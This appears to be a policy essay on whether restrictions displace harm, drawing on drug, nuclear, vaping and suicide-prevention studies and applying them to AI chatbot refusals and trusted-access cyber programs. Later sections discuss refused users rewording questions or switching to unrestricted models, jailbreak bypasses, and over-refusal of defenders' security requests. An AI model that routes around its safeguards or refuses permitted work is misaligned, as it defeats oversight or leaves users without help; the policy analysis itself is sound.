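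Most of the young people who missed out on antidepressants seem to have gone without treatment instead. Earlier studies that Lu and colleagues cite found no increase in psychotherapy or other drug treatments to make up for the fall in prescriptions. If going without treatment caused all the extra poisonings, there was one for roughly every 350 untreated patients aged 10 to 17, which is possible for a group with serious depression. Because the study counted poisonings among everyone in the health plans, the increase would already account for any poisonings that the warnings prevented.

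### Did suicide attempts really rise?

The dispute is mostly about using such poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues relied on an earlier study that found about 80% of them were suicide attempts, but acknowledged that the measure picks up only about 38% of all attempts. According to Spielmans and colleagues, two of the researchers who had run that earlier study then objected that it was not a good measure for this purpose. They added that five other studies had found no increase in suicide attempts or suicides among young people. The BMJ, which published the exchange, quotes them as writing that "the evidence shows no increase in suicide attempts or deaths".

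In reply, Lu's team reported checks in three of its own health systems, where the share of poisonings that were attempts ranged from 35% to 80% depending on the place and age group. If 80% were attempts, accidental and recreational poisonings alone would have had to more than double to produce the 22% rise among the youngest group, but if 35% were, an increase of one-third would have been enough. Stimulant overdoses were rising in those years, so an increase of one-third is plausible.

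Some of the study's own results also fit its explanation poorly. Among girls aged 10 to 17, antidepressant use fell by 35%, but poisonings hardly changed. Among boys of the same age, use fell by only 26%, but poisonings doubled. If missing treatment caused the poisonings, one would expect a larger rise among girls. When Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by any drug, the rise among young adults disappeared, although a smaller rise remained among adolescents.

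*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature. Of the 34 studies it identified, 11 met its standards for limiting bias. Several showed that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor patients more closely, but the one study that measured this found no sign that they did. The review also reports marked increases in poisonings and suicides. Patient Care (2024), a medical trade publication, quotes Soumerai as recommending that the FDA consider moving the boxed warning to the routine warnings or perhaps dropping it.

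Lu was first author and Soumerai last author on the disputed 2014 study, and they swapped places for the review, so the review is not independent of that study. Lu and colleagues found no rise in suicides, so the reported rise must come from other studies. Spielmans and colleagues doubt all research of this kind, because many things besides prescriptions affect suicide rates and the result can depend on the years chosen. They note that in more recent data, suicides among young Americans rose along with antidepressant prescriptions.

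So the warnings almost certainly reduced treatment, including among adults over 30, whom they did not cover. Whether they increased suicide attempts is much less certain. Repeated reviews of the same kind of data probably can't settle that question, because the main disagreement is about what the hospital records measure.

### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany, which had 17 reactors, shut eight of them within months and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. The grid had to replace the lost nuclear power with electricity from other plants, so the diversion shares depended on which plants had spare capacity rather than on what electricity users chose.

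Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on German power plants to estimate how much of the lost nuclear output each source replaced. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The main replacements were coal and imported electricity. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of that coming from about 1,100 deaths a year due to air pollution. In the published version, the estimate is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

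The researchers calculated the number of deaths from the extra pollution, using other studies of how pollution affects mortality. Nobody observed these deaths individually. Research on soot and other fine particles is extensive, so there is little doubt that the pollution caused some extra deaths, but their number and the money value placed on each are uncertain.

A stronger criticism is that the response to Fukushima mostly brought closures forward compared with Germany's original plan. Germany had decided in the early 2000s to phase out nuclear power and extended its reactors' lives only in late 2010. The phase-out may also have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster. If so, a comparison that holds renewable energy fixed makes the closures look worse than they were.

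The closures also removed the risk of an accident in Germany. If a serious accident would cost €500 billion, the closures, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would break even if they prevented one every 60 to 170 years. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 900 years. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that the benefits would exceed the costs only if policymakers greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

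After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which made electricity more expensive. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts, up to 38%. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

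The evacuation around Fukushima led to about 1,200 deaths, many of them among frail and elderly people, while radiation caused few or none in those years. The evacuation was a precaution, so most of the deaths linked to the accident came from the responses to it.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of higher prices from that of everything else that changed after the disaster. The government also urged people to save electricity, most strongly where power was scarcest. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns led to more deaths in hot weather, when people used less air conditioning. If the campaigns also led people to heat their homes less, Neidell and colleagues may have attributed some deaths to prices that the campaigns caused. Deaths from either cause would still be consequences of closing the reactors, so this objection affects the explanation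 for the deaths more than the total number.

### Banning flavored e-cigarettes

In the summer of 2019, young Americans who vaped began to be hospitalized with severe lung damage. By February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 2,807 hospitalized patients and 68 deaths. Investigators traced the outbreak mainly to vitamin E acetate, an oily additive in illicit cannabis products. Before the cause was clear, Massachusetts temporarily banned the sale of all vaping products, and several other states moved to ban flavored nicotine e-cigarettes.

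Flavored nicotine products were not the main cause of the lung injuries, so banning them could do little to prevent them. But the states also wanted to curb teenage vaping, which had been rising fast, and most teenagers who vaped used flavors. The bans could still have done good if they kept young people from vaping without leading others to smoke.

Some people seem to have switched to cigarettes after restrictions on e-cigarette flavors. In *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2023) compared retail sales in places with and without restrictions. Shops sold 12 to 15 more cigarettes, depending on the version of the paper, for every small e-cigarette pod they did not sell because of a restriction. Such a pod holds roughly as much nicotine as a pack of 20, so cigarettes would have replaced well over half of the lost nicotine. But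 the sales data mostly leave out online sellers and vape shops, so the true ratio could be quite different if vapers moved to those sellers or if vape shops lost sales too.

Surveys avoid that problem by asking people what they use. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) found that state restrictions reduced daily vaping among people aged 18 to 29 by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2 points, compared with trends elsewhere. If all the new smokers were former or would-be vapers, about 60% of the people the restrictions kept from vaping daily smoked daily instead.

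Whether that is too high depends on how harmful vaping is. If people who give up both products suffer no harm, the break-even share is the harm of vaping divided by the harm of smoking. If vaping is a tenth as harmful as smoking, a ban does net harm once more than 10% of vapers switch to cigarettes. If it is half as harmful, the break-even share is 50%. A diversion share of 60% would exceed both. But a ban could also prevent teenagers from ever becoming addicted to nicotine, and these studies are too short to measure that.

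The evidence on teenagers is weaker. *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales of Flavored Tobacco Products in San Francisco, California* (Friedman, 2021) compared high school students in San Francisco with those in other school districts. After the city's ban, the odds that a student had recently smoked were more than twice what the trend elsewhere predicted. San Francisco adopted the ban in 2018, before the lung injuries, and it covered menthol cigarettes as well as e-cigarettes.

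Critics then pointed out that the San Francisco survey labeled 2019 took place in late 2018. The ban had formally begun that July, but the city did not start enforcing it until January 2019, and most shops were still selling flavored products in December. Students may have reacted to early changes or to publicity, but the survey could not measure the effect of the ban once the city enforced it. The result also rests on one city and one survey after the ban began, so an unrelated local change could explain it.

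Saffer and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive E-cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use among Youth and Adults*, used four national datasets to study the statewide bans. They found that young adults vaped less and smoked more, which supports the survey result for that age group. For adolescents, they found only hints of more smoking, and trends in the states with bans had already differed from those in other states before the bans. Adults aged 25 and over did not change either habit measurably.

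### Making OxyContin harder to crush

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its OxyContin pills, a strong prescription painkiller, with a version that was hard to crush and turned into a gel in water. People who misused the original pills often crushed them to snort or inject, which released a full day's dose, or much of it, at once. No single incident prompted the change, but it belongs here because it happened very quickly and researchers could measure the consequences unusually clearly.

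Misuse of OxyContin fell after the pills were reformulated to deter abuse. *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) surveyed people entering treatment for opioid addiction. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug dropped from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% less than two years later. Of 103 patients interviewed about the new pills, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the deterrent, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most commonly heroin.

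Such interviews give rough diversion shares but don't measure deaths. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had. If the new pills pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in the states with more misuse, and they did, beginning soon after the change. The researchers estimated that the change could explain up to 80% of the threefold increase in US heroin deaths after 2010.

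In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) searched the data for the month in which each trend changed, instead of assuming it. Opioid use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. The increase was larger in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get. They concluded that each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so ΔH in the formula was about zero for the reformulated pills.

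The balance may have worsened later. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that states with more misuse before 2010 also had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, which is much stronger than heroin. A count that stopped after three years would have missed these increases. Powell and Pacula argue that the new pills brought more customers to illegal markets, which then grew and changed.

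*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) presents the most serious challenge to these findings. Other companies' generic pills contained the same active ingredient, oxycodone, and remained easy to crush. Using detailed sales records, Zhang and Guth found that people moved from OxyContin to the generics and that the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin deaths. They argue that places with heavy use of generic oxycodone later had more heroin deaths, and that earlier studies wrongly blamed OxyContin because they left the generics out.

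Their result shows how much can depend on listing the right alternatives, but it doesn't easily explain why heroin deaths began to rise within weeks of the change. Other events could account for some of the timing. Around the same time, for example, Florida began closing clinics that sold painkillers to almost anyone. The studies by Alpert and Evans and their colleagues used different methods and reached similar conclusions, and addicted patients said they had switched to heroin. The move to heroin is therefore the best supported of the displaced harms in these five cases, even if 80% is too high.

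### How firm the evidence is

The table separately rates how well the studies show that people or power companies switched to an alternative and how well they show that the restriction caused more harm as a result. The air travel row covers only baggage screening, because fear of flying is not a restriction.

| Restriction | Evidence of a move to the alternative | Displaced harm | Evidence that the restriction caused the harm |
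|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screening at US airports | Strong for fewer passengers; indirect for more driving | Road deaths | **Weak**: a rough calculation, probably far too high |
| US warnings on antidepressants | Strong for less treatment | Suicide attempts | **Weak**: the measure of attempts is in dispute |
| Nuclear closures in Germany and Japan | Strong for more fossil fuel | Deaths from air pollution and cold | **Moderate**: modeled deaths in Germany; other causes hard to exclude in Japan |
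| Bans on flavored e-cigarettes | Moderate for young adults; weak for teenagers | Disease from smoking | **Moderate** for more smoking among young adults; nobody has yet measured the disease |
| Harder-to-crush OxyContin | Strong for less OxyContin misuse; fairly strong for more heroin use | Heroin deaths | **Fairly strong**: two methods agree, but one reanalysis finds no effect |

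## When does a restriction reduce harm without moving it elsewhere?

Five cases like these can't show how often restrictions move harm elsewhere, because researchers tend to look for displacement where they already suspect it. In other cases, deaths have fallen after governments removed a common danger, with much less sign that people switched to something equally dangerous. Much of the best evidence comes from suicide prevention, even though one might expect almost everyone who loses access to one method to find another.

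### Britain's household gas

British homes once used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide and switched to natural gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

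By these figures, gas suicides fell by about 2,300 a year while suicides by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. Even if all the additional suicides by other methods were by people who would otherwise have used gas, they offset only about 12% of the fall in gas suicides.

Other figures suggest more switching. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, calculate from another source that suicides by other methods rose by 28% over about a decade, which would have canceled nearly half of the gain. This increase doesn't fit Clark and Mayhew's totals, probably because the two calculations cover different years.

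There is little doubt that gas suicides fell. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found a decline among men and women of every age that closely followed the fall in the gas's carbon monoxide content. Kreitman considered whether changes in how officials classified deaths could explain the decline, and concluded that the cleaner gas was the likely cause and that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary groups could have had such an effect. But Kreitman also found that suicides by other methods had generally risen, markedly in some groups.

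Part of that rise may have had nothing to do with gas. Unemployment was also rising, and Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that it had a correlation of 0.88 with suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980. But two trends can rise together by coincidence, so this doesn't rule out switching.

*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) reports that a rise in fatal drug overdoses partly offset the restriction's benefit among women and younger men. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly and suicides by every other method fell. Doctors prescribed the most dangerous sedatives and antidepressants to older men more often than to younger ones, so having an alternative in the house was evidently not enough to make people use it.

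The Netherlands also made its household gas less toxic, but its total suicide rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973. In Lim and colleagues' figures, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people while other suicides rose by 34.2. People switching methods could therefore explain at most 40% of the rise in other suicides, so something else was also pushing suicides up. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clark and Mayhew argued that a similar background rise had hidden the benefit of less toxic gas in both the Netherlands and Scotland, but they acknowledged that their data could not rule out displacement.

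### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Many people who overdosed had done so on impulse, using whatever was already at home.

Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, compared deaths in England and Wales with the trend before the law. They estimated that there were 765 fewer suicides and probable suicides from paracetamol in the 11 years after it, a fall of 43%. A more cautious method gave a fall of 36%.

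People don't seem to have stopped taking paracetamol overdoses. At the Oxford hospital that the researchers monitored, non-fatal cases averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 afterward. The same researchers had earlier found that people took fewer tablets. The law therefore seems to have worked mainly by making overdoses less deadly, which doesn't require anyone to stop overdosing or switch to another method.

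Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, doubted that the law had caused the fall in paracetamol deaths. They found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen similarly. The aspirin comparison is weak because the law limited aspirin packs too. The antidepressant comparison is stronger, since the law did not affect those drugs. Paracetamol deaths had also peaked in 1997, before the law took effect. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that readers might be puzzled by such doubts when average annual deaths had fallen from 212 to 154.

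The 2013 study partly answers Morgan and colleagues. Deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, less than paracetamol deaths did, and without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths in late 1998. But the sudden drop disappeared when the researchers moved the starting point to January 1998, when manufacturers began changing their packs. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), which assessed 20 earlier reviews, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed. The law probably saved lives, but perhaps fewer than 765.

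Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith could not estimate how many people switched to other suicide methods, though suicides overall were falling. They also checked whether stomach bleeding had increased, as it might have if people had replaced paracetamol with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescriptions for those drugs rose, but gradually and in line with other painkillers, and hospital admissions for bleeding rose briefly before declining. The researchers had no data on over-the-counter sales, where any switching would mostly have occurred.

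Ireland set even lower limits in 2001, yet overdoses there were about the same size as in England because people used more packs. Shops in Ireland may have enforced the rules less strictly. A limit does little if people can easily buy more.

### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and pesticides accounted for most of the deaths. The government had already banned several of the most toxic products, and between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more. In one large group of hospital patients, those three had caused 75% of deaths from pesticide poisoning.

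*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) uses police records to compare suicides after the restriction with the trend from 2001 to 2010.

| Suicides in 2015 | Difference from the earlier trend | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 937 fewer | 574 to 1,389 fewer |
| By other methods | 394 more | 188 to 578 more |
| All methods | 495 fewer | 191 to 828 fewer |

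The rows don't add up exactly because each comes from a separate model. For every ten pesticide suicides the bans seem to have prevented, there were about four more suicides by other methods than expected. Knipe and colleagues call the increase small, and the rate of suicide by other methods rose only 2% between 2011 and 2015. But that rate had been falling before the bans, so it was 23% higher than expected. Switching methods may have canceled a substantial part of the benefit, but far from all of it.

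Knipe and colleagues considered other explanations for the overall fall. Farmers used less pesticide from 2010, but use partly recovered in 2013 while pesticide suicides kept falling. Health care was improving and unemployment was declining, but neither changed abruptly enough to explain such a sharp drop. The study covers only one country and has no comparison group, so it can't rule out every other cause.

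Later bans in Sri Lanka had a very different result. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. After the country banned three highly toxic pesticides, the chance that a pesticide poisoning was fatal fell by 67%. Pesticides also made up a smaller share of poisonings, and medicines, which are much less likely to kill, made up a larger one. From 2015, the government restricted four much less toxic pesticides for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The share of poisonings that involved pesticides did not fall, and those poisonings became about twice as likely to be fatal (the rise is smaller in the raw figures). Noghrehchi and colleagues suggest that people had moved to more toxic products.

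The hospitals recruited fewer patients in the later years, so the size of that increase is uncertain. The evidence is still unusually useful because the cases involved the same country and type of restriction but differed in whether the remaining products were safer or more dangerous than the banned ones.

### The pattern across countries

Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. Across the 29 restrictions with enough data, suicides by the restricted method fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people. Suicides by other methods barely changed, with a median fall of 0.09. If everyone had switched to an equally deadly method, suicides by other methods should usually have risen by about as much as suicides by the restricted method fell.

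They also looked for a link between the two changes. Complete displacement would give a slope of −1, and they found −0.06. This is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems. The equation printed with their graph suggests that they predicted the fall in the restricted method from the change in other methods, instead of the reverse. Other methods varied widely for unrelated reasons, so this would pull the slope toward zero even if many people had switched.

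Household gas is the main exception to the favorable pattern. After 13 countries or regions made their gas less toxic, suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, which Steeg and colleagues report as evidence that people switched methods. After pesticide bans, they report, total suicides fell along with pesticide suicides.

### Does crime just move around the corner?

Clark and Mayhew argued from the gas story that if blocking an opportunity could prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should also prevent burglaries and thefts. Situational crime prevention uses measures such as better locks and lighting to make a particular crime harder or riskier. Critics often say it only moves crime elsewhere.

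Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of such projects. These contained 574 checks for side effects, such as whether crime had risen in a neighboring area. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell somewhere the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where a project ends.

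Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare a project's direct effect with its effects on nearby areas. When crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area, so the projects still reduced crime overall.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* describes these percentages as only a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so the percentages don't give the probability that a new project will displace crime. Each evaluation supplied more than five checks on average, so a few large studies could strongly influence the totals. Researchers also mostly look near the project and could miss a burglar who moves across town. To address that concern, later work pooled 43 evaluations of projects in medium-sized or large areas and found that displacement was uncommon there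 too.

### What makes displacement more likely?

Comparing these cases with those where harm moved suggests five conditions that matter.

**A restriction prevents less harm when the alternative is close and cheap.** People who misused OxyContin could often buy heroin, which gave them much the same effect. A nearby alternative can also weaken a restriction without defeating it, as with barriers on bridges. In a pooled analysis that Lim and colleagues cite, suicides fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at sites without them, for a net fall of 28%. On those figures, the increase elsewhere canceled about two-fifths of the gain. But the alternative must also be acceptable to the person, as the older British men who did not switch to overdoses show, and an outsider can easily misjudge that.

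A restriction is more likely to reduce harm without moving it elsewhere when the need passes quickly. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can save someone's life even if nothing else changes. Addiction and depression last much longer. A person who can't get OxyContin today will still want an opioid tomorrow, and a teenager who doesn't get an antidepressant may remain depressed for months.

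**A small obstacle matters more when the act is less planned.** People with a lasting problem can still act on impulse, so impulsiveness is a separate factor from how long the need lasts. The Australian study *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* endorses smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but describes them as unlikely to stop people from poisoning themselves again.

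**A restriction can reduce harm even when many people switch, if the alternative is much safer.** Sri Lanka's two rounds of pesticide bans are the clearest example. How dangerous the alternatives are can also change over time. In Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues' *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (2020), two insecticides that had caused 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier hospital study caused 56% in 2011–16. The total was smaller by then, but the increased share shows which products regulators should look at next.

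A restriction is more likely to move harm elsewhere when suppliers can profit from meeting the remaining demand. Heroin dealers gained customers when OxyContin became harder to misuse, and they had a financial reason to seek more. After Britain stopped supplying homes with poisonous gas, nobody had a business reason to bring it back.

The successful restrictions also left ordinary use of the product almost untouched, which gave most people no reason to look for an alternative. British families could still cook with gas, people with headaches could still buy paracetamol, and Sri Lanka's rice yields kept rising. The warnings on antidepressants, by contrast, led many patients to go without treatment.

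### Applying the conditions to AI

Nobody has tested these conditions on chatbots, so the table below applies them by analogy to three kinds of request that a company might refuse.

| | A defender asks for help with malicious code | Someone asks whether two drugs interact | Someone asks for a suicide method in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close, cheap alternative** | Yes, for teams with another model ready | Usually: a pharmacist, a helpline or a web search | Yes: another chatbot or a search engine |
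| **Lasting need** | Until the intruder is gone | Until the person decides whether to take the drugs | Often short |
| **Impulsive act** | No | Sometimes | Often |
| **More dangerous alternative** | Often not, but delay is costly | Safer for some people, worse for others | Depends on whether it gives the method |
| **Suppliers meet the demand** | Yes, openly | Little need to for ordinary questions | Some companion sites do |

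These conditions suggest that most defenders who can switch models will do so, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyze its attackers' commands. Most serious attackers will probably switch too, because they plan ahead and have a lasting motive. Refusing security requests will therefore prevent little harm unless the restricted model is much better than the alternatives.

For questions about drug interactions, the prediction depends on who is asking. Someone about to start a new prescription has time to ask a pharmacist, but someone who is hiding drug use and has already taken one drug will probably guess.

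A request for a suicide method made during a crisis is most like the cases in which restrictions worked. The impulse may pass, and every obstacle allows more time for that to happen, so refusing to provide the method is likely to prevent some deaths, even if some people look elsewhere. The argument doesn't extend to someone in crisis who asks for comfort or help staying safe, because refusing that person is more like withholding treatment.

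### Where the comparison fails

Poisonous gas was itself the means of harm, so people were safer without it. A chatbot supplies information, and when it refuses to answer a question about combining two drugs, the person still has the drugs. If they have already decided to take them together, the refusal only deprives them of a warning. Withholding protective information can therefore put people in more danger.

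Switching chatbots is also far easier than switching shops. Someone who wants more paracetamol than one shop will sell has to go to another, and that trip gives the impulse time to fade. Opening a second chatbot takes seconds and usually costs nothing, and many of the refused users in Kireyev's data simply tried the first one again. Either way, the delay may be too short for the impulse to fade.

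Restrictions also differ in how much of the supply they cover. Once suppliers had cleaned up British gas, no household could choose the old kind. Catalytic converters, which remove most of the carbon monoxide from car exhaust, had less consistent results. Suicides by exhaust fell in several countries but rose in Australia in the decade after it required the devices. Lim and colleagues think this is because cleaner gas reached every home fairly quickly, whereas converters came only with new cars, and older cars stayed on the road for years. Similarly, when one company makes its chatbot refuse certain requests, other companies' chatbots stay the same.

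## How can substitution be counted before and after a restriction?

In the first days after an incident, a company or regulator has no natural experiment to learn from. It can still roughly estimate where blocked users will go, choose a restriction that gives them less reason to leave, and arrange to check the estimate later.

### Before acting

A first estimate takes four steps:

1. Name the blocked users. Last month's logs show who asks the questions that the restriction would block. People who may be in danger belong in a separate group.
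2. List their three likeliest alternatives. Going without is usually one, and rewording the question for the same chatbot may be another.
3. Give a low, middle and high harm rate for each alternative.
4. Compute the break-even share for the most dangerous alternative and compare it with the best guess of the real share.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop answering questions about combining drugs. The chatbot gets a million of these questions a year, and 20 end in serious harm (all numbers here are invented). The company's experts disagree about the harm rates of the alternatives, so it treats their low, middle and high estimates as equally likely.

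| Where blocked users go | Expected share | Serious harms per million (low / middle / high) | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search or a pharmacist | 50% | 8 / 10 / 12 | 4 to 6 |
| Nowhere (going without) | 40% | 10 / 20 / 40 | 4 to 16 |
| An unrestricted model | 10% | 40 / 50 / 80 | 4 to 8 |
| **All blocked users** | 100% | | 12 to 30 |

The restriction could prevent 8 serious harms a year or cause 10 more. With the restriction, the average total is 20, the same as without it. The restriction breaks even if the unrestricted model's share is 10%, which is also the company's best guess.

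The company would gain more by finding out what happens to people who go without than by studying the unrestricted model, even though that model is the most dangerous alternative. If the harm rate among people who go without is 40 per million, the company should drop the plan, and if it is 10 or 20, it should go ahead. Knowing that rate before deciding would prevent an average of 2.2 serious harms a year, compared with 0.8 for knowing the unrestricted model's harm rate and 0.3 for knowing that of web search.

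Even a perfect count of the people who switch would be hard to interpret unless we also know the rate of harm among people who go without. The break-even share for the unrestricted model is 21% if going without leads to 10 harms per million, but there is no break-even share if it leads to 40.

The company could get a rough figure within days by having toxicologists read 2,000 past conversations. A sample that small would probably contain no cases of serious harm, so the toxicologists would count the people who were about to take a dangerous combination without knowing it, then use medical records to estimate how often that combination does serious damage. They only need to find out whether the rate of serious harm is above or below about 23 per million.

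In this example, the company has time to count even in an emergency. Even if the restriction would prevent all 20 harms and displace none, a three-day delay would allow only about 0.16 serious harms (20 × 3/365), far fewer than the company can expect to prevent by reading the conversations first.

If an attack is already in progress, though, a company should restrict first and count substitution while the restriction is in force, with an end date already set. Anthropic has said that if someone is using a bypass to cripple power grids or banks, it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

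Having a testing process in place before an incident also helps. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a permanent process in which two US agencies would reproduce each reported bypass, test it on other companies' models and grade its severity before the government chose a response. In June 2026 the government imposed its export controls more than two weeks before Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models.

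### What US agencies have to count

US agencies have had similar instructions since 2003 in Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on analyzing regulations. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the 2003 text with a proposed replacement, which OMB adopted later in 2023. In 2025 the White House ordered OMB to revoke the replacement, and OMB brought back the 2003 text that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

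The 2003 text defines a countervailing risk as a harmful consequence of a rule that isn't already included in its direct costs, such as light trucks becoming less safe because of a fuel-economy standard. Agencies should consider these risks together with a rule's side benefits, quantify both where possible, and hold both to the same standard of evidence as the main effects. They can skip formal analysis of minor or highly speculative effects, and should prioritize effects that could change which option looks best. If they can't quantify an important effect, they should calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the rule's net benefit. The break-even share applies the same idea to switching.

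The Circular includes side benefits, which addresses much of Rascoff and Revesz's complaint about one-sided analysis. But it applies to federal agencies, so a company that changes its chatbot can ignore it.

Companies could also use this arithmetic to oppose any restriction. Almost every restriction leaves some alternative that a lobbyist can call more dangerous, and often only the company has data on who would switch. This concern is reasonable given the history of risk tradeoff analysis.

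The Circular's standard of evidence gives some protection, because a company can't expect a guess about displaced harm to count as much as a measured benefit. A regulator can also demand the logs of any company that predicts its users will leave, and have independent experts choose the harm rates. If the restriction stays in force in the meantime, the company gains nothing by delaying. If a company argues that refusals are pointless because a competitor would answer, that is a good argument for a rule that covers both companies.

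### Which restrictions invite the most switching?

No study has compared all the forms a restriction can take, so the ratings of switching in this table are judgments.

| Form | Switching it invites | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | High among people who urgently need an answer | People who know no better source |
| Partial answer | Lower, if general information is enough | People who need the missing detail |
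| Fallback to a weaker model | Low for easy questions, higher for hard ones | Experts |
| Trusted access | Low among members, unchanged for everyone else | Legitimate users who can't qualify or can't wait |
| Age limit | Probably high among attached users | Teenagers who relied on the chatbot |
| Full withdrawal | Highest, because every user must switch or stop | Users who need time to adopt another product |

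Partial answers look promising after Zheng and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has shown that partial answers keep users from leaving. Full withdrawal also drives away people whose requests were never a problem, and once they have set up another model, they may keep using it for everything.

How much a fallback lowers performance is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores for two versions of one model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Mythos 5.1, the trusted-access version, scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1, the public version, which passes blocked security tasks to Opus 4.8, scored 55.8%. The stricter safeguards seem to lower the score by about five points, though some of the gap could be chance.

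A company also has to decide which requests to restrict. The framework by Linder and colleagues, summarized in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, rates each request low, moderate or high on five measures of risk and benefit. One sample policy allows a request only if it has low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular warns that this strict policy would probably block many useful requests. It would also block harmless questions with no defensive benefit, such as a curious student's.

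### A working trusted-access scheme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security workers models with looser cyber safeguards. It has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it covers** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids |
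| **Who can apply** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Number of users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their registration details and confirm that they use certain security controls, which get stricter with each tier. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or credit for finding a flaw. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse. Members still can't use the models for extortion or mass destruction of data, and a classifier may still block work their tier allows.

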